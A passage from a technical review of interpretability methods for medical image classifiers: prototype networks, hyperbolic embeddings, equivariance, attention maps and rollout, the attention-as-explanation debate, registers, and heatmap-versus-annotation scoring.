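where ε is a small number that keeps the score finite. If ε is 0.0001, the score is 9.2 at distance 0, 4.6 at distance 0.1 and 0.7 at distance 1.

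The network takes each prototype's highest score in the grid and computes a weighted sum of these scores for each species. In one of Chen's examples, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 against a prototype of a clay-coloured sparrow's head and 1.447 against a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. Training starts with a weight of 1 for a species' own prototypes and −0.5 for all others. With those weights, the two scores would contribute 3.954 − 0.724 = 3.23 to the total for the clay-coloured sparrow.

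Training also moves each prototype onto the nearest feature vector from a real image of the same class, so developers can display the corresponding piece of that image. A version for chest X-rays could show part of a new X-ray beside part of an earlier patient's X-ray.

*This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of these models, gives three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: its last layer is a simple linear model, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The design guarantees the first two, but only experiments can show whether the prototypes are meaningful. Chen and colleagues claim that the network has a "transparent reasoning process", but they relied on the resemblance between its procedure and human reasoning and did not measure how interpretable its individual units are.

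In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested that resemblance. They argued that a network should score two patches as similar exactly when a person would see them as similar. They found pairs that were similar only by the network's score and others that were similar only to a person.

Their first experiment added noise too faint for people to notice, changing each affected pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. In one example, the network had correctly matched a prototype of a bird's head to the head in a new photograph. After the noise was added, it matched the prototype to the bird's stomach, with an even higher score. It still predicted the right species, so checking its accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

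In the other experiment, the team compressed the images of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files before training. When they gave the network uncompressed test images of those species, the similarity scores dropped sharply, although the compressed and uncompressed versions looked almost the same to people. Accuracy also fell, which suggests that the network had learned to use traces of compression. The display showed only pairs of bird parts, which did not reveal this.

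The noise experiment required a deliberate search for a harmful pattern, and such a pattern is unlikely to arise by chance. The compression experiment is closer to practice, since developers of the early COVID-19 classifiers also combined images from different sources. A chest classifier could display two similar patches of lung even though the match depended on the scanner. Hoffmann and colleagues still consider prototypes useful in many cases. They found that training on altered images made the matches more robust but reduced accuracy.

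Later researchers have tried other repairs. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) explains the prototypes themselves, for example by showing whether a match depends on colour, texture or shape. Oghbaie, Araújo and Bogunović (2025), in *PiPViT*, redesigned the network for OCT scans, which show the retina in cross-section. PiPViT treats each feature of a vision transformer as a prototype, instead of measuring distances to separate prototype vectors, and encourages every patch to match mainly one prototype. It is also trained to assign differently altered copies of a patch to the same prototype, which should reduce the kind of instability that Hoffmann's team found. The last layer gives most prototypes zero weight and none a negative weight, so a doctor can read the result as a scoring sheet.

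Oghbaie and colleagues then tested whether the prototypes matched something doctors recognise. Using labels for whole scans, they trained PiPViT and five other prototype networks to distinguish normal retinas from those with drusen, which are yellow deposits under the retina. On 105 test scans, they compared the 1,132 drusen that experts had marked with the regions highlighted by each network's most important drusen prototype. Average precision summarises how many drusen a prototype finds and how many false alarms it raises, and a perfect score is 1.

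| Network | AUC for drusen versus normal | Average precision for marked drusen |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 1 | 0.272 |
| PiPViT | 0.99 | 0.227 |
| ProtoPShare | 1 | 0.158 |
| ProtoTree | 1 | 0.100 |
| PiP-Net | 0.994 | 0.023 |
| ProtoPFormer | 1 | 0.001 |

All six networks classified the scans almost perfectly, but ProtoPFormer's main drusen prototype hardly ever matched the marked drusen. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that a prototype represents the feature it is labeled with.

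PiPViT also did slightly worse than the original ProtoPNet. Oghbaie's team responds that ProtoPNet's maps are coarse and that its prototypes repeat one another. Using two prototypes instead of one raised PiPViT's average precision to 0.25 and left ProtoPNet's almost unchanged at 0.273. The team deserves credit for publishing these results, but an average precision of about a quarter, for one kind of lesion, is weak support for the claim that the prototypes are "semantically and clinically relevant".

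### Hyperbolic embeddings

An embedding is the position a network gives an image in its feature space. In hyperbolic space, the amount of room grows exponentially with distance from any point, which suits branching hierarchies. Image models often use the Poincaré ball, where every point lies less than 1 from the centre in ordinary length. The hyperbolic distance between points x and y is

d(x, y) = arcosh(1 + 2‖x − y‖² / ((1 − ‖x‖²)(1 − ‖y‖²)))

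For a point at ordinary distance r from the centre, the hyperbolic distance from the centre simplifies to ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)). This is 1.1 at r = 0.5, 2.9 at r = 0.9 and 5.3 at r = 0.99, and it grows without limit as the point approaches the edge.

Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Image Embeddings*, proposed using an image's distance from the centre of the embedding space as a measure of confidence, because their networks tended to put clear images near the edge and ambiguous ones near the centre. They trained a network on handwritten digits and then gave it characters from various alphabets. In three of four embedding sizes, distance from the centre separated the digits from the other characters better than the highest class probability did. With 32 dimensions the margin was small, at 0.859 against 0.846 on a scale where 1 is complete separation.

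*Hyperbolic Image Segmentation* (2022) found that confidence tended to rise with a pixel's distance from the nearest boundary between objects, which makes sense because pixels near a boundary are harder to classify. Estimating confidence took one pass through the network, compared with 1,000 for the alternative in that study. *Learning Along the Arrow of Time* (2025) also supports the link between position and uncertainty, using everyday photographs.

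The geometry alone does not make distance from the centre a measure of confidence. Khrulkov and colleagues note that all points in hyperbolic space are equivalent, and that the centre is special only because the rest of the network uses ordinary geometry. A different training procedure can give the same distance another meaning. In *Multi-Scale Representation of Follicular Lymphoma Pathology Images in a Single Hyperbolic Space* (2025), images of cell nuclei lie near the edge and images of wider tissue lie nearer the centre, so the distance reflects scale. A doctor who read it as confidence would wrongly conclude that the model was less sure about tissue than about nuclei.

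Two papers show how much the meaning of a point's position depends on the developer's choices. *Hyperbolic Geometry for Open-World Object Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery* (2026) adds a training penalty that pushes unknown objects towards the centre, so that distance from the centre measures uncertainty. It then rescales the distances within each image, so the same distance can give different uncertainty scores in different images. *Uncertainty-guided Compositional Alignment with Part-to-Whole Semantic Representativeness in Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses position to represent how well part of a scene stands for the whole. Its results were slightly worse when it used hyperbolic distance from the centre instead of ordinary length.

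This reading of distance from the centre can also fail in spaces with many dimensions. Moreira, Costeira and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperbolic vs Euclidean Embeddings in Few-Shot Learning*, studied networks that learn new classes from a few examples, often with about 1,000 dimensions. In an ordinary ball with that many dimensions, the inner 90% of the radius contains only 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁶, of the volume. They proved that volume in hyperbolic space also concentrates near the edge. The training objective also pushes embeddings outwards, and the best results came when all images lay at the same distance from the centre, where that distance gives no information about any particular image. An ordinary network with a fixed radius matched or beat the hyperbolic ones in most of the experiments.

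This doesn't contradict the digit results, which used at most 32 dimensions, but it does mean that a developer should plot the distances for real films before treating them as a measure of confidence. *Hyperbolic Learning with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) found that distances varied for images, while text stayed at the edge. If a medical model behaved the same way, a doctor could not compare a report's position with a film's.

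Two newer papers test what a model's geometry contributes. *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* (2026) measures how much an embedding's distance from the centre reveals about a known hierarchy beyond what the angles between embeddings already show. *How Hyperbolic Are Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models?* (2026) tests trained models with and without the step that maps features into hyperbolic space. If removing that step hardly changes a medical model's results, its developer has little reason to credit the geometry for them.

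*HypCBC* (2026) places medical images in a two-dimensional hyperbolic display, which it calls "geometrically meaningful", and calculates how mixed the labels are among each training image's 15 nearest neighbours. Neighbours tended to share a diagnosis, while images from different sources overlapped. This suggests that images close together in the display have similar diagnoses, at least in the training set, but it doesn't show that distance from the centre indicates certainty.

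### Networks that respect symmetries

An equivariant network guarantees how its output changes when its input changes in a particular way. For a transformation T, such as a quarter turn,

f(T x) = T f(x)

If f outlines tumours on a microscope slide, rotating the slide rotates the outline. For a classifier, the corresponding property is invariance, f(T x) = f(x), so the probability stays the same when the slide is rotated. This is useful because slides have no natural top or bottom.

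The guarantee is not a reason for the decision, because even a classifier that relies on a shortcut can satisfy it. Let h be the classifier that detects only the drain, and let R be a quarter turn. Define

f(x) = ¼ [h(x) + h(Rx) + h(R²x) + h(R³x)]

Rotating the film by a quarter turn only reorders the four terms, so f is perfectly invariant to that rotation. But f still depends entirely on the drain. Knowing the symmetry therefore doesn't explain the output, because an explanation has to identify what the output depends on.

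A person can use the guarantee to predict one thing, that a rotated slide will get the same answer. On a pixel grid, the guarantee can be exact for quarter turns but is usually approximate for other angles, because the software has to estimate values between pixels. Developers also have to choose the right symmetry. A chest classifier that is invariant to mirroring cannot tell a left pneumothorax from a right one, and a doctor needs to know the side before inserting a drain.

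### Evidence for interpretability by design

Bektaş and Gönen object that explanations of a finished black box are approximations and can mislead. An explanation that is part of the calculation avoids that particular problem. Their strongest example uses gene data, not images. Multiple kernel learning gives each source of information its own kernel and learns how much weight each should have:

K(x, x′) = Σ_m β_m K_m(x, x′)

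In the study they describe, the model predicted tumour volume using kernels that each compared tumours on one biological pathway, a group of genes that work together. The method was at least as accurate as alternatives such as random forests and used far fewer features. The weights β_m have a clearer meaning than distances in a deep kernel because biologists defined the pathways before training. They still need careful interpretation, because training could split the weight in many ways between two pathways that carry the same information.

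Researchers can also use expert labels to try to give image features a similarly firm meaning. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Supervised Visual Representation Learning for Multi-Phenotype Lesion Interpretation in Medical VLMs*, train vision-language models so that, for instance, the distance between two lesions in feature space matches their difference in size. One test asked which of 16 squares in a CT image contained a lung nodule. Adding the method to MedGemma 1.5, a medical model, raised accuracy from 11.5% to 45.5%, compared with 23.5% for the best of three competing methods. Accuracy in describing the nodules rose from 10.5% to 49.9%. Some of these large gains may come from the detailed lesion labels used in training, and the results don't show whether a doctor could learn anything from the distances.

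The evidence for other geometric designs concerns only their accuracy. Wachira, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Combinatorial Network-Based Manifold Topological Deep Learning for Image Analysis*, split the pattern of brightness changes in a medical image into three mathematical components before classifying it. They measured AUC and accuracy on twelve datasets, and their method had the best average results on both the 2D and 3D images. When they gave the network only one of the three components, its AUC on adrenal gland scans fell from 0.923 to 0.518. This is good evidence that the other components help classification, but a radiologist would still need to know what a large value of each component indicates about a patient.

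PiPViT provides better evidence for interpretable design in imaging. Its average balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight, was 0.888 across four retinal datasets. The best conventional network reached 0.916 and a standard vision transformer 0.859, so the design lost little accuracy. Oghbaie and colleagues found that PiPViT sometimes gave too much weight to the vitreous, the gel that fills the eye, which is less relevant to retinal disease. They suggested limiting the analysis to the retinal layers, but noted that this would require extra outlining and could miss disease elsewhere. The prototypes were useful in practice because they helped the developers find this fault, although correcting it was harder.

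The chest classifier could have a similar scoring sheet. If one prototype consistently matched drains, a developer could set its weight to zero. Other prototypes might still respond to drains, so the developer would have to repeat the tests on edited films and untreated patients.

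## How attention maps are made and whether they show reasoning

Unlike PiPViT's scoring sheet, an attention map doesn't require redesigning the vision transformer, because every vision transformer already computes attention weights as it makes a prediction. The main argument for treating the map as an explanation is that these weights are part of the calculation rather than an estimate made afterwards. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) object in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that a map of the weights leaves out most of what an attention step does, along with every other kind of layer.

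### Queries, keys and values

In each attention step, the network multiplies every vector by three learned matrices, which gives each vector a query, a key and a value. The queries and keys determine the weights, and the values contain the information that the weights mix. If the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all 197 vectors, then

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

O = AV

Each entry of QKᵀ is the dot product of a query and a key, which is large when the two vectors are long and point in similar directions. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key, keeps these scores from growing as d increases. Softmax then turns each row into weights that add up to 1. The summary token's row of A contains its attention weights, and its row of O is the average of the values under those weights.

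An attention map shows A but not V. To see how much this can matter, suppose a network has a single attention step and a film has only three patches, over the shoulder, the drain and the heart. The scaled scores are 1.95, 0.69 and 0, so the weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The final layer converts the three values into contributions of 0, 3 and −1 to the score for pneumothorax, which is therefore

0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.5

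| Patch | Attention weight | Contribution of its value | Weight × contribution | Score if the patch is masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoulder | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Drain | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | −0.13 |
| Heart | 0.1 | −1 | −0.1 | 0.67 |

The attention map would highlight the shoulder. The shoulder's value adds nothing to the score, but its weight lowers the score by reducing the weights on the other two patches. Replacing the shoulder's value with zero leaves the score at 0.5. Masking the patch and rescaling the other two weights to add up to 1 makes them 0.67 and 0.33, which raises the score to 1.67.

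These results are consistent because zeroing the value tests what information the patch supplied, while masking tests what the score would be if the network had used only the other patches. Masking the shoulder changes the score more than masking either of the other two, but the shoulder had lowered the score. A radiologist who saw warm colours there would probably assume it had raised the score.

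### Choosing which weights to display

A real vision transformer produces far more attention weights than a picture can show. The base-sized version has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads that run in parallel, with their own queries, keys and values. Each head produces a 197-by-197 table of weights, so one film gives about 5.6 million weights, which the developer has to reduce to 196 colours.

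Attention maps usually show the summary token's attention in the last layer, as in *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* (Chung, Won and colleagues, 2025). That layer has 12 heads, and averaging across them can hide large differences. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) measured attention to words that reveal gender in a text classifier that predicted people's occupations. These words received 13.9% of the summary token's attention on average across the heads, but 99.7% in the head that gave them the most.

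Attention maps from the last layer are harder to interpret because the vector at each position has by then taken in information from many other patches, so its position no longer shows where its information came from. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, showed this in a six-layer text model that predicted whether a missing verb was singular or plural. They measured each word's importance by blanking it out and recording the change in the prediction. The rank correlation between importance and attention fell from 0.69 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, and in their examples the weights were almost uniform above the third layer.

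Their remedy, attention rollout, traces the weights back to the input. Rollout assumes that the two things a residual connection (or skip connection) adds together, the old vector and the output of the attention step, each supply half of the result. It then multiplies the layers together:

Â = ½A + ½I

rollout = Â_L × … × Â_2 × Â_1

Here A is the average of a layer's heads, L is the number of layers, and I is the identity matrix, which stands for the information a vector keeps.

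Suppose a two-layer network receives a film divided into two patches, one over the lung's edge and one over the drain. In layer 1, the vector at the lung's edge attends only to the drain, and the other vectors attend only to themselves. In layer 2, the summary token gives a weight of 0.8 to the lung's edge and 0.2 to the drain. A last-layer map would show four times as much weight on the lung's edge as on the drain.

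Rollout counts the vector at the lung's edge as half drain after layer 1. The summary token then keeps half of its own information and takes 0.4 from the lung's edge position and 0.1 from the drain position. The lung's edge itself therefore contributes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the drain contributes 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.3. Rollout ranks the drain above the lung's edge, reversing the other map's order, although both maps come from the same weights.

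In the verb model, rollout raised the last-layer correlation with importance from 0.29 to 0.71. The improvement was much smaller in a larger model that classified film reviews by sentiment, where the last-layer correlation with a gradient-based measure of importance was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

The original rollout formula includes skip connections but always gives them half the weight, however much information they carry. Two reviews, *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) and *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), mistakenly say that rollout ignores these connections, but they are right that it ignores the non-linear steps between attention layers. It also ignores the value vectors. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) makes the suitably modest claim that rollout describes how attention passes information along, not how the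 network's vectors change.

Multiplying many layers can also cause numerical problems. In *SkipPLUS*, Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024) found that products of small numbers sometimes shrank almost to zero. One method that used rollout gave nearly blank maps on a standard vision transformer but competitive ones on a larger model. Another method, which traces contributions through the whole network, gave noisy maps when it started from the first layer and much better ones from a later layer. Based on tests that included a model for bone X-rays, the team recommends summing the maps that start from each layer in the second half of the network. A hospital that replaces its network should therefore recheck the maps, even if the software that draws them stays the same.

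### Maps for a particular diagnosis

For a given film, raw attention and rollout produce the same map for every diagnosis, even if the film shows both a pneumothorax and a pleural effusion. This happens because the network computes its attention weights before the final layer turns the summary token into a separate score for each diagnosis.

Chefer's team made the map specific by using gradients. For a chosen class, their method calculates how strongly the score would respond to a small change in each attention weight. It also passes relevance backwards from the class score through the whole network, dividing it among the inputs of each layer so that the total stays the same. For each layer, it then computes

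Ā = I + mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ R)⁺

where ∇A contains the gradients, R contains the relevance, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and ⁺ replaces negative results with zero. As in rollout, the last step multiplies the layers together.

In a simplified version applied to the three-patch film, the gradient of the score with respect to each weight is the contribution of that patch's value, which is 0 for the shoulder, 3 for the drain and −1 for the heart. Multiplying these gradients by the weights gives 0, 0.6 and −0.1, and removing negative numbers leaves only the drain. The map correctly identifies what supported the diagnosis, but it does not show that the heart counted against it or that the weight on the shoulder reduced the weights on the other two patches.

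On photographs that contained two kinds of object, Chefer and colleagues obtained a different map for each kind, while rollout and raw attention could not separate them. They also compared the maps with outlines of objects in 4,276 everyday photographs, which tests only whether the maps are plausible. Their method classified 79.7% of pixels correctly as object or background, compared with 73.5% for rollout and 67.8% for raw attention. Their method still reached 78.3% when it used only the last layer, so most of the gain came from the gradients and relevance rather than from combining layers.

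### The debate over attention in text models

The best-known dispute over whether attention explains predictions began with *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019). Jain and Wallace mainly tested recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word, with one attention step added at the end. They reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction.

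Neither expectation held consistently. In the recurrent networks, the rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for online posts about hockey and baseball. In a simpler network that did not mix the words before the attention step, the correlation was about 0.65 for both. Jain and Wallace suspected that mixing lowered the correlations in the recurrent networks, because a weight shown over one word may apply to information from its neighbours.

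They then shuffled the attention weights of trained networks without changing anything else, which often made little difference to the prediction. They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but moved the output by no more than 0.01, and they often found some. For the three-patch film, weights of 0.10 for the shoulder, 0.35 for the drain and 0.55 for the heart also give a score of 0.5, but the map would now highlight the heart.

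Diabetes detection from hospital discharge summaries was an exception, because changing the attention weights did change many positive predictions. Jain and Wallace think this happened because a few words reveal the diagnosis. They also acknowledged that gradients are an imperfect standard of importance and that a text may have several valid explanations.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but rejected the experiments with altered attention weights. They argued that a network learns to compute its attention weights together with everything else, so weights inserted afterwards do not belong to any trained model. They also argued that attention can be one valid explanation without being the only one.

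They proposed four tests of their own:

- **Equal weights.** They forced networks to give every word the same weight. On two news tasks, performance fell by less than 0.01 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Attention was unnecessary there, so these tasks could not settle the debate.
- **Repeated training.** They trained the same network from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies anyway. For patients without diabetes it varied a great deal, which makes the alternatives that Jain and Wallace found less surprising.
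- **Borrowed weights.** They gave the recurrent network's weights to a simple network that processes each word separately. On the diabetes task, it scored 0.753 with the borrowed weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with equal weights.
- **Trained adversaries.** They trained whole networks to copy the original predictions while attending to different words. This was possible, but the attention differed less than in Jain and Wallace's experiments. Weights from one such network gave the simple network a diabetes score of only 0.503.

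The borrowed weights are the best evidence for attention, because they show that training had stored information about which words matter in the weights. But a weight can be useful on average without explaining a particular prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves concluded that their adversarial models should worry anyone who expects attention to give a single faithful account.

Pruthi and colleagues showed that a developer could exploit this freedom. During training, they penalised networks for attending to chosen words but left them free to use those words. In one recurrent network that classified people as surgeons or other physicians, attention to words that reveal gender fell from 50.3% to less than 0.1%, and accuracy stayed at 96.4%. Without those words, accuracy was 93.3%, so the network had evidently kept using them. When three graduate students saw the original attention, they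 judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. When they saw the altered version, they judged that it had influenced none. This test with students was very small, but the attention and accuracy results don't depend on it.

Some networks avoided the penalty by moving the information to neighbouring words before the attention step. Others made the vectors of the penalised words longer, so that a tiny weight multiplied a large value. In the three-patch example, a drain with a weight of 0.01 and a contribution of 60 would still add 0.6 to the score.

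A hospital could be misled in the same way without anyone intending to deceive it. A developer who knows about the drain shortcut might penalise attention to drains, hoping that the network will learn to use the lung's edge instead. The new maps would show no attention to drains whether or not the network had stopped using them, and the developer might take this as proof that the fix had worked.

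### What the two sides mean by explanation

*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) reviews the debate and traces much of it to the difference between faithful and plausible explanations. Jain and Wallace looked only for faithfulness. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that if an explanation needs only to be plausible, the existence of other explanations doesn't count against it, and researchers would have to ask people to judge its plausibility. If an explanation must be faithful, they saw value in Jain and Wallace's proposed test, provided that the alternative weights came from a trained model.

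The review also weakens a point both sides had agreed on. Neely and colleagues compared several explanation methods and found only slight agreement among them. A low correlation between attention and gradients is therefore weak evidence against attention, because gradients might correlate poorly with any other method too. Serrano and Smith provide more direct evidence. They removed the items that each method ranked as important, and found that removing those with high attention reversed the decision less often than removing those ranked highly by gradients.

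*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why researchers should use attention to explain predictions when other methods were designed to measure the importance of inputs. Bibal and colleagues answer that networks learn attention anyway, so it would be convenient if attention could also explain their predictions, and that the debate has prompted researchers to improve it. That convenience is a reason to study attention, but it doesn't justify a hospital choosing an attention map over a better-tested alternative.

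### Which arguments apply to images

The same arithmetic applies to images. Whenever a network adds up weighted values, a large weight can multiply a value that contributes nothing, and different weights can give the same total. Mixing is also a problem for images, and it may be worse in a vision transformer, which mixes information between patches in every layer.

Jain and Wallace's measurements are harder to transfer to vision transformers. They mostly studied networks with one attention step on top of a recurrent network, which could itself pass information between words. In a standard vision transformer, information can move between patches, or from a patch to the summary token, only through attention. The full set of attention weights is therefore a more plausible description of information flow than the weights from that single step, but a displayed map usually shows only a small part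 of the set.

Pruthi's team also tested a text transformer, whose attention maps hid its use of penalised words with almost no loss of accuracy. Vision transformers use the same attention mechanism, so until someone shows otherwise, a developer should assume that their attention maps can also hide which inputs the model uses.

Results also differ between tasks. In the work that Bibal's team reviewed, altering attention weights did little harm when recurrent networks classified a single text, but much more when they translated text or compared two texts. The team also repeats an earlier survey's warning that findings about images may not hold for text, because people understand the two so differently. Findings about text may likewise not hold for images, because a reader can assess the meaning of a highlighted word, but a highlighted patch of a chest film may contain a rib, a tube and the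 edge of a lung all at once.

### Attention on empty background

Attention maps from vision transformers also sometimes show bright spots on plain background, such as the sky in a photograph. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, traced these spots to image patches whose vectors become unusually long inside the network. They concluded that the network reuses patches that carry little information as storage for its internal calculations.

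On a chest film, a network might use the black area outside the body to store information about the rest of the film. A bright spot there could reflect that storage, in which case it is not evidence about the corner itself. It could also mean that the network relies on a side marker, as in the COVID-19 classifiers that DeGrave's team studied. A developer who dismisses every bright spot in the background as an artefact could miss such a shortcut. The developer can check the length of the patch's vector, but should also replace the corner with plain black and see whether the score changes.

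Darcet's team proposed adding a few extra vectors, called registers, to the network's input. Like the summary token, registers do not correspond to any part of the image, so the network can store information in them instead of in the background patches. The team reports that this removed the artefacts entirely and made the attention maps smoother, in networks trained with and without labels.

The original remedy requires retraining, which is expensive for a large network. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) avoids this by identifying the individual neurons that produce the long vectors and editing their activity in the trained network to imitate registers. This could help a hospital clean up the maps of a model it already has, but the edits change the model, so the hospital would have to repeat its tests of accuracy and calibration.

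*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) re-examines the problem across different transformer designs. It defines outliers as the longest 2% of a model's vectors and compares them with the rest. A comparison of this kind is necessary because every model has a longest 2%, whether or not it has artefacts. For a network with 196 patches, the cut-off would select about four vectors per film on average.

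Cleaner maps are not necessarily more faithful. Suppose half of the summary token's attention goes to registers. Registers don't correspond to any part of the film, so the developer leaves them out and rescales the remaining weights to fill the colour range. The radiologist then sees a clean map that shows only the other half of the attention. The registers may hold information from anywhere in the image, including the drain, and the map cannot show it. A developer who uses registers should at least report what share of the attention goes to them.

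### What evidence of reasoning would require

Even a perfect record of where information came from would not show what the network inferred from it. Reversing the sign of every number in the final layer of any chest classifier flips every diagnosis but leaves the attention weights unchanged. Two models that reach opposite conclusions about every patient can therefore have identical attention maps, both for the last layer and with rollout. A gradient-weighted map would distinguish them, because its calculation starts from the score.

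Such a map still doesn't show what the model inferred from the highlighted area, since a highlight at the top of the lung could come from the lung's edge, a skin fold or a drain. The problem is worse for a negative result. On a film that scored 0.03, raw attention at the top of the lung could mean that the patches there counted strongly against a pneumothorax, or that they had no effect on the score.

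To claim that a network reasons from the lung's edge to a pneumothorax, a developer would need evidence of three things. First, the network must represent the edge differently from a tube or a fold. The developer can test this by training a simple classifier to tell them apart using only the network's internal vectors. Second, the network must use this information, since a network can contain information that it never uses. The developer must therefore change the information about the edge inside the network and check that the diagnosis changes with it. Third, the diagnosis should respond correctly to new films, for example by turning negative when an editor replaces the lung's edge with a skin fold and leaves the drain in place.

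None of these tests is possible with attention weights alone. Bibal's team describes a similar conclusion from Grimsley and colleagues, who argue on philosophical grounds that attention weights cannot by themselves provide a causal explanation, because nobody can isolate their link to the output from the rest of the model. The maps can still help researchers choose experiments, such as editing out a tube that the maps repeatedly highlight.

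### Designs that make the map part of the decision

Some developers respond by changing the network so that its prediction is a sum of contributions from separate patches. A recent example for medical images comes from Zhang, Nejdl and Tang (2026), in *SAP-ViT*. Their network processes patches in the usual way but does not use the summary token for the diagnosis. Instead, it gives each patch's final vector e_i a weight α_i and computes the score for class c as

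score_c = b_c + Σ_i α_i (w_c · e_i)

where w_c and b_c are numbers that the final layer has learned for that class. The terms of the sum are exact contributions, like the 0, 0.6 and −0.1 in the three-patch example. Training also penalises weights that are spread over many patches, so that the evidence is more compact and easier to read.

SAP-ViT did not lose accuracy compared with a standard vision transformer or IA-ViT, an earlier design that trains a network to make predictions and explanations together.

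| Dataset | SAP-ViT | Standard vision transformer | IA-ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours, MRI | 0.993 | 0.973 | 0.905 |
| COVID-19, chest X-ray | 0.955 | 0.929 | 0.658 |
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 0.909 | 0.888 | 0.713 |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.878 | 0.780 | 0.559 |

SAP-ViT was 2 to 10 percentage points more accurate than the standard network. The largest gain was on the smallest dataset, which has 780 images, and the standard network's results on that dataset varied widely between runs. On pneumonia, the gain was no larger than the variation between runs. The results are good evidence that the design loses little or no accuracy on these tasks, but weaker evidence that it improves accuracy.

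IA-ViT lost between 7 and 27 points, which would be a lot to give up for an explanation, but these figures may exaggerate how much the design reduces performance. Its average sensitivity across the three breast ultrasound classes was 0.341, about what a program would get by always giving the same answer, which suggests that training failed on this dataset.

The map that a doctor sees is still a problem. SAP-ViT's formula gives the exact contribution of each final vector, but these vectors have already mixed information from across the film, so one at the lung's edge with a large contribution may contain information about the drain. The team therefore trained a second model to estimate which input patches the information in each final vector came from. They describe its estimates as approximate and not guaranteed to match the true causal contributions.

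There are two further reasons to be careful with this map. It starts from the patches with the largest weights α_i, which are the same for every diagnosis, rather than those with the largest contributions. In the three-patch example, it would start from the shoulder, which contributes nothing. The second model then searches for input patches that resemble its estimate of the mixed-in information, but training pushes that estimate towards the patch's own original content. The map may therefore favour patches that look like the original patch over those that supplied the information.

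In tests that add or delete the highlighted regions, SAP-ViT did best on three of the four datasets but came behind rollout, Grad-CAM and another established method on pneumonia X-rays. The SAP-ViT team suggests that signs of pneumonia may be too spread out for a method that favours a few patches. Pneumothorax could pose the same problem, because its signs can extend along much of the lung's edge. Researchers disagree about the value of compact maps. Removing the penalty on spread-out weights made SAP-ViT's maps worse on all four datasets, but Bibal's team cites text experiments by Meister and colleagues in which concentrating attention reduced its agreement with other measures of importance.

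Jain and Wallace pointed to a stricter design, in which the network first selects part of the input and then makes its prediction from that part alone. If the selected patches go to a separate classifier that never receives the others, the rest of the film can affect the diagnosis only through the selection. A shortcut can still affect the selection, because the selecting network receives the whole film and could choose different patches when a drain is present. If the selected patches include the drain, the map will show exactly which pixels the classifier received, but not whether it based the diagnosis on the lung or the drain.

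## Comparing heatmaps with the regions doctors mark

The most common test of a heatmap in medical imaging is to score how well the highlighted areas agree with the disease regions experts marked on a set of images. The test doesn't take into account how the map was made. It is better than showing a few examples. Chung and colleagues found that they could show either accurate or inaccurate maps by choosing different images and methods. The score measures plausibility, meaning agreement with doctors, yet many developers present it as evidence of how the model works.

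### The pointing game and intersection over union

In the pointing game, a heatmap scores a hit if its highest value lies inside the expert's mark and a miss if it doesn't. Over a set of images,

pointing-game score = hits / (hits + misses)

Intersection over union, or IoU, compares areas. The researcher turns the heatmap into a region T and compares it with the expert's mark B:

IoU = area(T ∩ B) / area(T ∪ B)

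IoU is 1 when the two regions coincide and 0 when they don't overlap. Chung's team got T by keeping the top 5% of the heatmap's pixels and drawing the smallest rectangle that contains them.

Suppose a radiologist draws a box 40 pixels wide and 60 high around a pneumothorax, an area of 2,400 pixels. The heatmap's rectangle is 60 by 60, or 3,600 pixels, and the two overlap in a strip 20 wide and 60 high, or 1,200 pixels. Together they cover 2,400 + 3,600 − 1,200 = 4,800 pixels, so the IoU is 1,200 / 4,800 = 0.25. The IoU is the same wherever the heatmap's peak lies within its rectangle, but the map counts as a hit only if the peak is in the shared strip.

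### Scores for four ways of training the same network

Chung's team tested vision transformers on colon polyps, breast tumours on MRI, inflammation of the oesophagus, and abnormal bone X-rays. Medical experts drew boxes on 50 diseased images from each dataset. For each dataset, the team trained one network from scratch and three that started from weights pre-trained on everyday photographs. Of those three, one was pre-trained with labels, one with DINO and one with MAE, neither of which needs labels. The team scored Grad-CAM, last-layer attention, and the gradient-and-relevance method from Chefer's team.

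The attention maps for polyps gave the most striking result:

| Starting weights | Accuracy | Pointing game | Average IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (from scratch) | 96.0% | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| Pre-trained with labels | 99.7% | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| DINO | 99.6% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| MAE | 99.6% | 0.96 | 0.67 |

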